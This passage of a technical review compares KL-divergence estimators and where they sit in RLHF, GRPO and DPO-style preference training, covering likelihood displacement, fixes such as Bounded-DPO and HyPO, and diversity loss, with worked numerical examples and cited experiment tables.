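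When a response has many tokens, putting k1 in the reward can give the full sequence-level gradient, whereas putting k2 or k3 in the loss has the drawback of per-token losses described earlier.

### The two-answer example again

Suppose the policy sets its probabilities through a single logit for the favoured answer. The table gives the average gradient of each penalty with respect to that logit. Training moves the logit against the gradient, so a positive value means the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference.

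| Estimator and placement | Equivalent to | Policy at 0.9 and 0.1 | Policy at 0.999 and 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| k2 in the loss | Reverse KL | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| k1 in the loss | No penalty | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse minus forward KL | −0.20 | −0.49 |

As the policy's probability of giving the rare answer approaches zero, the reverse KL gradient nearly vanishes, while the forward KL gradient grows. In theory, putting k3 in the loss therefore seems to protect that answer much better.

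This protection holds on average but is very uneven across samples. When the common answer has probability 0.999 and the rare one 0.001, a sample of the common answer contributes a gradient of 0.0005 and a sample of the rare one contributes 498. About 99.9% of the forward KL gradient therefore comes from the one sample in a thousand that gives the rare answer. If the program draws 16 responses per prompt, 98.4% of groups contain only the common answer and get almost no gradient from the penalty. A group that does contain the rare answer gets a very large one, which many training programs would shrink because they cap the size of each update. The reverse KL gradient also comes mostly from samples of the rare answer, but each contributes only 6.2.

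*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports this kind of instability in language models that refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it from left to right. It applies the estimators to whole sequences. With k3 in the loss, the gradients spiked severely. With k1 in the loss, the estimated KL fell below zero, which a true KL cannot do, and the gradients grew uncontrollably. Training with k2 was stable. Whole sequences make the problem worse for k3 because a log-ratio of −10 is easy to reach over hundreds of tokens, and k3's exponential term is then e^10, or about 22,000.

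The negative numbers in the last row of the table mean that k3 in the reward drives the policy further from the reference. When the policy's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, k3 is 0.14 for the common answer and 2.39 for the rare one. Putting k3 in the reward therefore penalises the rare answer more, even though the policy already gives it too rarely. k1 avoids this because it keeps the sign of the log-ratio, which is −1.61 for the rare answer, so that answer earns a bonus.

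### GRPO's unintended forward KL

GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt, normally uses k3 in the loss. Its penalty therefore acts as a forward KL at each token, with the preceding text sampled from the policy.

Tang and Munos argue that this penalty is an accident, because it comes entirely from a term, e^(−ℓ) − 1, that is in k3 only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant c still leaves an unbiased estimate of reverse KL, but the estimator's gradient in the loss becomes c times that of forward KL. With c = 0 the estimator is k1 and the penalty disappears. Tang and Munos call the result a bug, whereas *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* treats the choice of divergence as part of the algorithm's design.

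The error changes the policy that training produces. In simulations with 100 outputs and a random reward for each, Tang and Munos found that the policy trained with k3 in the loss approached the forward-KL optimum derived earlier and stopped getting closer to the reverse-KL one. Using more samples per update brought the policy closer to the reverse-KL optimum only when the gradient was correct.

The placement matters more when the policy moves far from the reference. Near the reference, the two directions have almost the same gradient. At policy probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, it is 0.097 for reverse KL and 0.100 for forward KL. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, and k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at each level of KL as the correct gradient. They then trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B model by minimising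 reverse KL, a task in which the two models start far apart. The correct per-token gradient reduced the divergence steadily and the sequence-level gradient reduced it faster, but k3 in the loss made little progress.

Preference training gives a further reason for concern, because the penalty there has to hold back text that the reward model overrates. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 10^(−12). Under k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss, the penalty pushes against that token with a weight of 27β. Under k3 in the loss, the weight is β · (1 − e^(−ℓ)), which can never exceed β, however improbable the token is under the reference. With β = 0.1, a GRPO advantage of 1 would outweigh it ten to one. This is how forward KL's weak penalty on gibberish appears in the gradient. The experiments with GRPO and its relatives described below would not reveal this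 weakness, since they all use verifiable rewards.

### Four placements on mathematics problems

Shah and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from the MATH benchmark, rewarding correct final answers and testing β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each update used five fresh samples per prompt from the current policy.

| Estimator and placement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
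|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable | Stable |
| k3 in the loss | Stable | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable at β = 1, possibly at 0.1 | Unstable at every β except 0.1 |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

The results match the derivations well. k3 in the reward is the only combination that can push the policy away from the reference, and it was the only one that failed every time. k1 in the loss should behave like training without a penalty, and it did in the stable runs. Shah and colleagues suggest that the noise it adds destabilised the others. The paper's text lists Qwen with k1 in the loss at β = 0.1 among the stable runs, but a figure caption lists it among the unstable ones.

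Of the two stable settings, k1 in the reward produced the better models. Shah and colleagues tested both on two sets of mathematics problems and, as out-of-domain tasks, on college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. At β = 0.05, the average advantage of k1 in the reward was 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on science for Qwen, and 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on science for Llama. These are relative improvements, so a gain of 6.21% on an accuracy of 60% would be 3.7 percentage points.

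In another run, Shah and colleagues tested whether the gradient or the estimator was responsible by training Qwen with k3 in both the reward and the loss, at β = 0.1. Using the same estimator in both places supplies both parts of the gradient, so it should correct k3's gradient. In the two-answer example at 0.9 and 0.1, the two k3 gradients are −0.20 and 0.40, which add up to the correct 0.20. k3 in both places beat k3 in the loss alone and did best on the science questions, while k1 in the reward did best on mathematics. Since k3 in the reward alone had led to collapse, this is good evidence that the gradient matters more than the estimator's formula.

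The size of the advantage is harder to interpret because a weaker penalty worked better on these tasks, with both stable settings doing worse as β rose, and the same β does not make two penalties equally strong. The Qwen models trained with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference in forward KL, while those trained with k1 in the reward had lower entropy. Shah and colleagues say that these measurements do not explain the difference in accuracy. If k3 in the loss restrained the model more, a smaller β might have closed part of the gap. The smallest β in these runs was 0.05, which is 50 times the 0.001 at which Tang and Munos found no difference.

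In a separate experiment, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, with β = 0.1. Training without any KL penalty worked best. Using k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward again tended to do harm.

The penalty was more useful when the training data were out of date. Large training runs often generate responses and update the model in parallel, so the policy has already changed by the time it learns from a response. Shah and colleagues reproduced this delay with Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a number puzzle, at β = 0.005. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward, or no penalty. The same held for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, where k1 in the reward again gave the better final model. None of the four penalty settings has the correct gradient when the samples come from an older policy, so the derivations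 do not fully explain this result.

Placement also matters with such data because PPO and GRPO reweight each token by how much its probability has changed since the program generated it. Yao and colleagues point out that this correction applies to a penalty in the advantage but not to the usual penalty in the loss. The two algorithms also stop reinforcing a token once its probability has moved too far in the direction of its advantage. For that token, the cutoff removes the effect of both the reward and any penalty inside the advantage, while a separate penalty in the loss keeps acting.

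### When the reward is normalised

Yao and colleagues found that GRPO training collapsed on all three Qwen3 models when the KL penalty was in the reward, but not when it was in the loss or left out. This seems to contradict the case for putting the penalty in the reward.

The likely cause is GRPO's normalisation, which also divides a penalty in the reward by the group's standard deviation, so the effective β changes from prompt to prompt. The penalty doubles when half of the responses to a prompt are correct, because the rewards then have a standard deviation of 0.5, and becomes ten times as strong when only 1% are correct and the standard deviation is about 0.1.

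Putting the penalty in the reward distorts the advantages more when every response in a group is correct. Without the penalty, the rewards would be identical and the model would learn nothing from the group. Suppose four correct responses have penalties of 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. After normalisation, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, as large as those that normally separate right answers from wrong ones. Dividing the penalty coefficient β by a thousand would not change these advantages, because it would shrink the penalties and their standard deviation by the same factor.

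Yao and colleagues trace the problem to the objective GRPO optimises. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the pass rate is p, GRPO's normalised update increases 2 · arcsin(√p) instead of p. Because this function is not linear, subtracting a penalty before normalising has a different effect from subtracting it afterwards. Normalisation also merges the penalties of all tokens in a response into one number that every token shares. Their method, FRPO, avoids both problems by subtracting the KL after normalisation.

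This largely reconciles the two sets of experiments. Shah and colleagues used algorithms that compare each response with the others in its group without dividing by the standard deviation. Putting k1 in the reward is sound under those algorithms and under PPO as InstructGPT used it. With GRPO, the equivalent is to apply k1 after normalisation.

### Other divergences under PPO

Wang and colleagues compared the two placements in a setting without verifiable rewards, as part of their work on f-DPO. They used PPO to train GPT-2 Large on IMDB film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They tested reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and α-divergence penalties, each at four values of β between 0.01 and 0.3.

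Wang and colleagues found that training became unstable with forward KL or Jensen-Shannon in the reward. Moving either penalty, or an α-divergence, to the loss gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence. They attribute the instability to PPO's value function, which learns to predict the reward still to come and is hard to learn when the penalty fluctuates. For example, if the reference considers a sampled token 100 times as likely as the policy does, the forward KL penalty in their reward is (π_ref/π_θ) · log(π_ref/π_θ), or 460 before multiplying by β. The Jensen-Shannon penalty is 64, and reverse KL gives a bonus of 4.6.

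Large fluctuations may be only part of the problem. The forward penalty is highest for outputs that the policy gives too rarely, so in the reward it has the same fault as k3. In the two-answer example at 0.9 and 0.1, its average gradient is −0.75, while the true gradient of forward KL is 0.40. A less noisy version of the estimator, which Wang and colleagues describe in an appendix, still gives −0.35. In the loss, that version gives 0.75, which is too large but has the right sign. Both explanations predict that forward KL should work better in the loss, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

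The same experiments compared PPO with f-DPO. On the film reviews, f-DPO reached a higher reward at a given divergence than PPO with either placement, even though PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. Wang and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic HH, with the PPO penalty in the loss. GPT-4 rated the f-DPO models' answers to MT-Bench questions as comparable to PPO's and in some cases clearly better. DPO-style training has no separate penalty to put in the wrong place, which may have helped f-DPO, but PPO is also harder to tune.

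### What recipes and libraries do

Early RLHF recipes, including those of Stiennon et al. and InstructGPT, put k1 in the reward, and Lambert's textbook still gives this as the reference form. GRPO made k3 in the loss common in 2024, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used it too. Tang and Munos also list the open-source training libraries TRL and Open Instruct among the projects that the faulty gradients may affect.

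Some recent methods keep the penalty in the loss but match the estimator to the intended divergence. In *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train reasoning models with either a forward KL penalty, which has the form of k3, or a reverse KL penalty, which is k2. Both penalties have the intended gradient at each token.

Others have dropped the penalty, including DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO for reasoning. Shah and colleagues say the aim is to let the model explore further and to save memory, since training without a KL penalty doesn't require running a reference model. They also report that Prime-RL, the library they used for their parallel training runs, seems to have removed its KL loss. *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods k1 k2 k3 in RLHF* (Hu, 2025) describes a reverse KL constraint as typical of both RLHF and training with verifiable rewards,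 with DAPO as an exception.

Developers can usually choose whether the penalty sits in the reward or in the loss. Shah and colleagues list the settings in three popular libraries (VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL) that put the k1 estimator in the reward. Each library has separate options for the estimator and its placement, so two runs with the same β can have penalties that differ in direction as well as strength. Readers therefore can't tell from β alone which penalty a model was trained with.

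All of these estimators also assume that the outputs come from the current policy. The documentation for the k3 function in TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, includes a warning about this. When the tokens come from any other source, such as the responses in a preference dataset, the average of k3 is still never negative, but it no longer estimates the KL in either direction.

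## Should the constraint fall on chosen, rejected or sampled outputs?

DPO's loss compares the chosen and rejected responses only with each other, so it can keep falling while both lose probability to responses outside the dataset. Researchers have tried to prevent this by adding terms on the chosen response, the rejected response, or text that the policy or the reference model generates. Only a term on the policy's own samples acts directly on the responses that the policy has started to produce instead.

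### What the DPO loss leaves unconstrained

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives a probability of 0.4 to the chosen response, 0.4 to the rejected response, and 0.2 to a third response that appears in no preference pair. The table compares two policies that training might produce, with β = 0.1.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen | DPO loss | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
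|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Intended policy | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.192 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 1.30 |
| Displaced policy | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.49 | 1.21 | 2.65 |

In both policies, the ratio of chosen to rejected is 100 times what it was under the reference. The difference between the chosen and rejected log-ratios is therefore log 100, or 4.6, and both policies have the same DPO loss (0.01 at β = 1). The displaced policy, however, gives the chosen response only a quarter of its original probability and produces the unseen response nine times out of ten. KL in either direction would favour the intended policy, but the DPO loss has no term for the unseen response.

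In likelihood displacement, the chosen response loses probability to other responses during preference training. Pipano and colleagues trace it to the fact that a penalty covering only the dataset's responses leads to the same loss as one covering all responses. The function behind reverse KL, u · log u, is lowest at u = 1/e, so such a penalty favours lowering the probability of the dataset's responses. They therefore recommend functions whose minimum is at 1 or above, such as the one in SquaredPO. They prove that this condition is necessary to rule out displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

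The DPO loss allows displacement but does not necessarily cause it. If each of the three responses had its own independent logit, gradient descent on this loss would raise the chosen logit, lower the rejected one and leave the third unchanged. By the time the loss reached 0.49, the chosen, rejected and third responses would have probabilities of about 0.94, 0.01 and 0.05. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the related point that DPO has no preference signal for a response that never appears in the dataset.

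In a language model, all responses share the same parameters. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of log π_θ(y_w) and log π_θ(y_l). A small DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, which changes the log-probability of the chosen response in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l.

The chosen response becomes less likely whenever the overlap g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². This can happen when the two responses are similar, because lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers the probability of the chosen one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, give an example from UltraFeedback in which both responses say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen one adds that he is the protagonist. They found a positive overlap in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs for a Llama-3-8B model after supervised fine-tuning. Displacement requires the overlap to exceed ‖g_w‖²,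 not just zero, so 71.4% is an upper limit on the share of pairs that would lose chosen probability through their own updates at that point in training.

Once displacement starts, it tends to continue. In Pipano and colleagues' summarisation experiment, 99.63% of the chosen responses that DPO made less likely in the first epoch became even less likely in each of the next three. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the starting model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. With SquaredPO, only 4.21% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch continued to do so in each of the next three. Its win rate after four epochs was 51.0%, much better than DPO's but barely an improvement on the starting model.

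Displacement is not always harmful, because the best response may be missing from the dataset. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, simulated 100 responses, each described by 16 features that determined its reward. The preference pairs covered 50 of them and left out the best one. DPO made the preferred responses less likely and the unseen best response more likely, as did reinforcement learning with a reward model, because what they learned about the features carried over. In a second simulation with no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality. (Plain gradient descent on independent logits from a uniform start would have lowered it, so this second result may depend on the optimiser.)

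So whether displacement helps depends on how well the model generalises from the pairs. A later section covers a case where it goes badly and refusals lose probability.

### Terms on the chosen response

The obvious remedy is to penalise a fall in the probability of the chosen response. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this inside the DPO loss. Write r_w for β · log( π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) and r_l for the same quantity for the rejected response. The loss is

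−log σ( r_w − r_l − λ · max(0, −r_w) ).

When the chosen response is at or above its reference probability, the extra term is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. When it is below, the penalty grows with the log-ratio of the reference probability to the policy's. With λ = 5, the displaced policy's loss rises from 0.49 to 0.82, which is higher than at the start of training.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, object that the model can still offset the penalty by lowering the rejected response's probability further. In the example, cutting that probability by another factor of 1,024, from 0.001 to about one in a million, brings the loss back to 0.49 while the chosen response's probability stays at 0.1. For a 200-token response, each token's probability has to fall by only about 3.4%.

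A likelihood term avoids this loophole because it sits outside the sigmoid:

L_DPO − κ · log π_θ(y_w).

This is DPO plus ordinary supervised training on the chosen response. The added term grows without limit as the chosen response becomes less likely, however unlikely the rejected one is. κ is hard to choose. DPO pushes up the chosen response's log-probability with a weight of β · σ(r_l − r_w), which is 0.05 at the start of training when β = 0.1 and shrinks as the policy separates the pair. The likelihood term's weight stays fixed at κ. At the common setting of κ = 1, it is therefore 20 times DPO's weight at the start, and the ratio grows as DPO's weight shrinks.

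Cho and colleagues describe the likelihood term as a forward KL from the distribution of chosen responses to the policy. This is close to a forward KL penalty towards the reference model if the reference was itself trained on chosen responses, as it was in their main experiments. But a dataset usually has only one chosen response per prompt, and repeated training on that response pushes its probability towards 1. If the reference model gives the response a probability of 0.4, a penalty towards the reference would pull the policy's probability back towards 0.4.

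Cho and colleagues' method, Bounded-DPO, protects the chosen response by limiting how much the loss can fall when the rejected response becomes less likely. In the loss, it replaces π_θ(y_l), the policy's probability of the rejected response, with a mixture of that probability and the reference model's. With equal weights, the mixture in the example can never fall below 0.2, so once the rejected response is rare, the only way to reduce the loss much further is to make the chosen response more likely. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the chosen response keeps at least half of its reference probability if every training step lowers the loss.

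The table compares these losses on the three-response example, again with β = 0.1.

| Loss | Reference | Intended policy | Displaced policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| DPO with likelihood term, κ = 1 | 1.61 | 0.71 | 2.79 |
| Bounded-DPO, equal mixture | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

All three alternatives favour the intended policy and make the displaced one worse than no training.

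Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO made both the chosen and rejected responses less likely, while the other three methods made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The likelihood term pushed the chosen response's probability towards 100%. Both it and DPO moved the policy far from the reference, whereas DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO kept it close. The loophole in DPO-Positive therefore had little effect here, although the method let some unseen responses gain probability in a small simulation with four responses per prompt.

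The effect on benchmarks was smaller:

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B (%) | IFEval, 7B (%) | GSM8K, 0.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once. IFEval has 541 prompts, so its scores have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Bounded-DPO scored highest in every column, but none of the IFEval gaps is large enough to rule out chance. Preventing displacement clearly changed the probabilities, but it is less clear whether it made the models better at these tasks.

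DPO-Shift takes a different approach and weakens the push against the rejected response. It multiplies r_l by a factor f between 0 and 1:

−log σ( r_w − f · r_l ).

A training step now changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to ‖g_w‖² − f · g_w · g_l. Suppose ‖g_w‖² is 1, the overlap g_w · g_l is 1.2 and ‖g_l‖² is 2. Under DPO, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 0.2 units per step. With f = 0.75 it rises by 0.1, but the gap between the two responses widens by only 0.4 units instead of 0.6. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever the overlap is positive but smaller than ‖g_l‖², and they recommend keeping f close to 1. Where the overlap is negative, the method slows the rise of the chosen response's log-probability, which is the opposite of what they intend.

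Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B with f either fixed or changing linearly during training. Chosen responses ended up more likely than under DPO, and the policy ranked slightly fewer test pairs correctly. They also report better results than DPO on MT-Bench and in a direct comparison of responses. But a smaller f has little effect on which policies have a low loss. At f = 0.75, the loss is 0.53 for the intended policy in the example and 0.55 for the displaced one. DPO-Shift mainly changes the path of training, and offers little protection if the policy ends up displaced anyway.

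### Terms on the rejected response

Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large with DPO to write positive film reviews and tracked the sequential KL, which is the sum of next-token KLs along a given response. It grew much faster along rejected responses than along chosen ones. Their method, token-level direct preference optimisation (TDPO), adds a forward KL term to control this.

The term follows from treating each token as a separate decision. With a reverse KL penalty at each token, the value Q of choosing token z satisfies

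Q(z) = β · log( π_θ(z)/π_ref(z) ) + a term that depends only on the prefix.

As with Se-DPO, the last term does not cancel between the two responses. Zeng and colleagues remove it by subtracting the average of Q over tokens drawn from the reference model. The average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over those tokens is minus the forward KL, so what remains is

β · log( π_θ(z)/π_ref(z) ) + β · KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ ).

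Adding this up along each response and taking the difference gives the first loss, TDPO1:

−log σ( r_w − r_l − δ ), where δ = β · SeqKL(y_l; π_ref‖π_θ) − β · SeqKL(y_w; π_ref‖π_θ).

A forward KL thus appears in a method that began with a reverse KL penalty. But only the rejected-response term in δ works as a constraint. Training lowers the loss by reducing δ, either by decreasing the KL along the rejected response or by increasing it along the chosen one, so TDPO1 rewards drift on chosen responses.

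TDPO2 corrects this by stopping the gradient through the chosen response's KL. This KL still enters the loss, but its gradient no longer pushes the model to raise it. A weight α on δ sets how strong the remaining constraint is. Zeng and colleagues found that an α of 1 or more made it harder to increase the reward on the film reviews, and they used 0.5 elsewhere.

Chosen and rejected responses always share the prompt as a prefix, and often some opening words. At these shared positions, the two KL terms in TDPO1 are equal and cancel. TDPO2 stops the gradient through the chosen response's term, so the rejected response's forward KL penalty remains at these positions and restrains the chosen response too.

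If each response in the three-response example is a single token with its own logit, TDPO1 is identical to DPO. In the same setting, TDPO2 with α = 5 stops at probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which leaves the unseen response at exactly its reference probability. At α = 0.5, the penalty never balances the preference term, so the policy keeps separating the pair, but the penalty still lowers the unseen response's probability whenever it rises above 0.2.

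Zeng and colleagues then trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic HH and compared TDPO with DPO and with the forward-KL version of f-DPO:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO, forward KL | 54.71 | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33 | 4.915 |

TDPO2 has the highest accuracy and the highest entropy, although methods that raise entropy usually lose accuracy. GPT-4 also rated TDPO2's answers on MT-Bench above those of the other methods.

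TDPO2's accuracy gain over DPO is doubtful. In Wang and colleagues' f-DPO experiments, plain DPO reached 67.19% with the same base model and dataset, only 0.14 points below TDPO2. The accuracy measures differ, though. Zeng and colleagues describe theirs as the accuracy of generated responses relative to the chosen ones, while Wang and colleagues compared implicit rewards on held-out pairs. The entropies are not on the same scale either, since DPO's is 3.196 in one paper and 12.25 in the other, although both drew 25 responses per prompt.

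These differences probably don't explain the gap, because forward-KL f-DPO scored almost the same in both papers (54.71% and 54.30%), and only the DPO result differed, by nearly 8 points. Some of that difference could be noise, since Wang and colleagues used a small test set. More likely, the DPO baseline in the TDPO paper was weak. Too much training, for example, could have lowered both its accuracy and its entropy. The evidence for TDPO2's higher entropy is therefore stronger than the evidence for its higher accuracy, but both advantages may be smaller against a well-tuned DPO model.

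### Samples from the policy

Terms on chosen or rejected responses still leave most of the response space to generalisation. Song and colleagues instead estimate reverse KL on text that the policy has just generated. Their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), minimises

L_DPO + η · KL(π_θ‖π_ref),

where the first part uses the fixed preference pairs and the second uses fresh samples. The samples need no labels, so there is no reward model to train. With η = 0.1, the loss in the example is 0.54 for the intended policy and 0.61 for the displaced one. About 90% of the displaced policy's samples would be the unseen response, so the penalty falls mostly where the probability has gone. HyPO's KL term has the correct gradient of reverse KL, as k1 does in the reward.

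The argument for HyPO is based on coverage. A reference model covers a policy with constant C if no response is more than C times as likely under the policy as under the reference. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs the reference to cover every possible policy, whereas RLHF needs it to cover only policies within a certain reverse KL of the reference.

The proof for DPO uses three responses, and the reference model can produce only the first two. Suppose DPO learns the rewards of those two almost perfectly, but each estimate is 0.01 too low. The equal errors cancel in the loss, but with β = 0.1 they multiply each of the two probabilities by exp(−0.1), or 0.905, and the missing 9.5% goes to the third response. The reference model never produces that response, so the reverse KL is infinite.

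RLHF avoids this outcome because its reward model gives bounded scores and its penalty applies to everything the policy samples. If the scores lie between −R and R, the reverse KL of the best policy is at most 2R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is 20 nats, which is loose but finite. HyPO adds a KL term to DPO that imposes a similar limit.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that a modest reverse KL can still allow a very large ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for a single response. If a policy gives a response a probability of 0.1 and its reverse KL is 1 nat, the ratio can be about e^10, or 22,000. The guarantee for RLHF is therefore useful only if the reference model covers the nearby policies reasonably well.

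Song and colleagues tested HyPO on Reddit summaries with two sizes of Pythia and three random seeds:

| Model | Method | GPT-4 win rate (%) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.17 | 44.90 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.44 | 27.07 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.39 | 68.95 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.50 | 48.98 |

HyPO won more often than DPO and stayed closer to the reference at both model sizes. Over five epochs of training, it also limited the growth in KL that DPO showed. Its win rate was still below PPO's, which suggests that a reward model has benefits beyond controlling the KL.

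For general chat, Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. DPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 28.4%, but lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75. HyPO, which constrains sampled text, reached 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and left the MT-Bench score almost unchanged at 8.09, as one would hope from such a constraint.

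The most important missing evidence is a DPO run with a larger β. Such a run might also have lowered the KL, and it would show how much of the gain comes from where HyPO applies its penalty. HyPO is also less convenient than DPO because it requires generating text throughout training.

### Samples from the reference

Forward KL doesn't require generating new responses during training, because it averages over the reference model's responses. The reference is frozen, so a developer can generate them once beforehand. The penalty then amounts to supervised training on those responses. Song and colleagues note that several other groups have added such a term to DPO.

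In the three-response example, forward KL is also lower for the intended policy (1.30 nats) than for the alternative (2.65 nats). But it protects against new text only indirectly, by keeping probability on text the reference already generates. As in the earlier gibberish example, it barely penalises a string that the reference would almost never generate.

Experiments outside language modelling seem to contradict this. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (Shan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) compares preference training with forward KL, reverse KL and no regulariser on simulated robots. The robots are controlled by diffusion models, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The table gives the change in success rate or score relative to the model before preference training.

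| Task | Forward KL (%) | Reverse KL (%) | None (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 40.0 | 21.7 | −42.1 |
| Open a drawer | 47.2 | 6.9 | −73.7 |
| Press a button | 58.6 | 60.9 | −100.0 |
| Walker | 75.4 | −88.7 | −95.1 |
| Hopper | 64.8 | −33.9 | −98.4 |
| Half-cheetah | 14.9 | −45.3 | −100.6 |

Forward KL did better than reverse KL on five of the six tasks. Reverse KL made the policy worse than before on the three locomotion tasks. On the two tasks where Shan and colleagues tracked likelihoods, the reverse-KL model showed displacement, meaning that both preferred and rejected behaviour became less likely.

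However, the comparison changes more than the direction of the KL. The forward version adds an explicit likelihood term on behaviour from the dataset. The reverse version is DPO, where the reference model enters only through the ratios for the two members of each pair. Shan and colleagues point out that this acts like a fixed offset inside the sigmoid. Their results are good evidence that an explicit term on real data can prevent displacement where DPO's implicit constraint fails, but they do not show that forward KL is better than reverse KL. That would require testing a version with reverse KL on the policy's own samples, as in HyPO.

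Their two-dimensional demonstration has a similar problem. The reward increases without limit in one direction. The reverse-KL model produced many points outside the original clusters, but even the exact optimum under reverse KL would shift each cluster towards higher reward. Under forward KL, the stated objective has no optimum, because a policy can raise its expected reward without limit, for a small penalty, by placing a little probability arbitrarily far in that direction. The forward-KL model stayed near the clusters because it learned only from preference pairs and the likelihood term, both of which used data from those clusters.

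*FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses forward KL in yet another sense. It trains an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected images. The generator is a flow model, which learns a velocity that carries random noise towards an image. FlowCPO fits one version of the velocity to the preferred images and a mirrored version to the rejected ones, so fitting the rejected images moves the actual model away from them. The forward KLs run from the distributions of preferred and rejected images to these two versions. FlowCPO has no penalty towards a reference model, although a slowly updated copy of the generator anchors both versions.

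When the training images came from the original generator, FlowCPO scored 0.84 on GenEval, a test of whether images match their descriptions, and 0.87 on rendering text. A flow-model version of DPO scored 0.81 and 0.74 at the same sampling setting. With images from other generators, FlowCPO was slightly ahead on GenEval, but training only on preferred images gave better scores on several measures of general preference.

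The results on rejected images are the most relevant to DPO. Training on preferred images alone reached 0.75 on GenEval, and adding the mirrored fit raised this to 0.84. Subtracting the error on rejected images instead, with the same weight as the preferred ones, gave 0.71 and much worse image quality. Han and colleagues note that a subtracted error can make the loss fall without limit, whereas both of FlowCPO's errors are positive. Bounded-DPO limits how much the policy can gain from suppressing a rejected response for the same reason. FlowCPO also became unstable when the weight on rejected images was ten times larger, so a loss with a lower bound does not guarantee stable training.

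Outputs from the reference model can also be used to push the policy away from that model, whereas a KL penalty would hold the policy close to it. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) penalises the policy for giving a high probability to the response that the reference model produces when it always picks the most likely token. (The method's abbreviation, DPOP, is also the usual one for DPO-Positive.) If that response were the unseen one in the three-response example, the penalty would counteract the displacement, but it would do nothing about probability that moved to any other response.

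## Can the choice of KL prevent loss of diversity in reinforcement learning?

Models trained with forward KL have kept more of their diversity in several experiments, but most of those experiments also changed the training data. The evidence that adjusting the reward helps is more limited but less confounded, and this method works with a KL penalty in either direction.

### The measured loss

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning. The RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar prompts, but their outputs were much less varied.

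Most recent measurements of diversity loss come from training with verifiable rewards and use pass@k. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, using GRPO without a KL penalty. On BIRD, the benchmark it was trained on, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 42.4% to 58.5%, while pass@16 fell from 75.0% to 67.7%.

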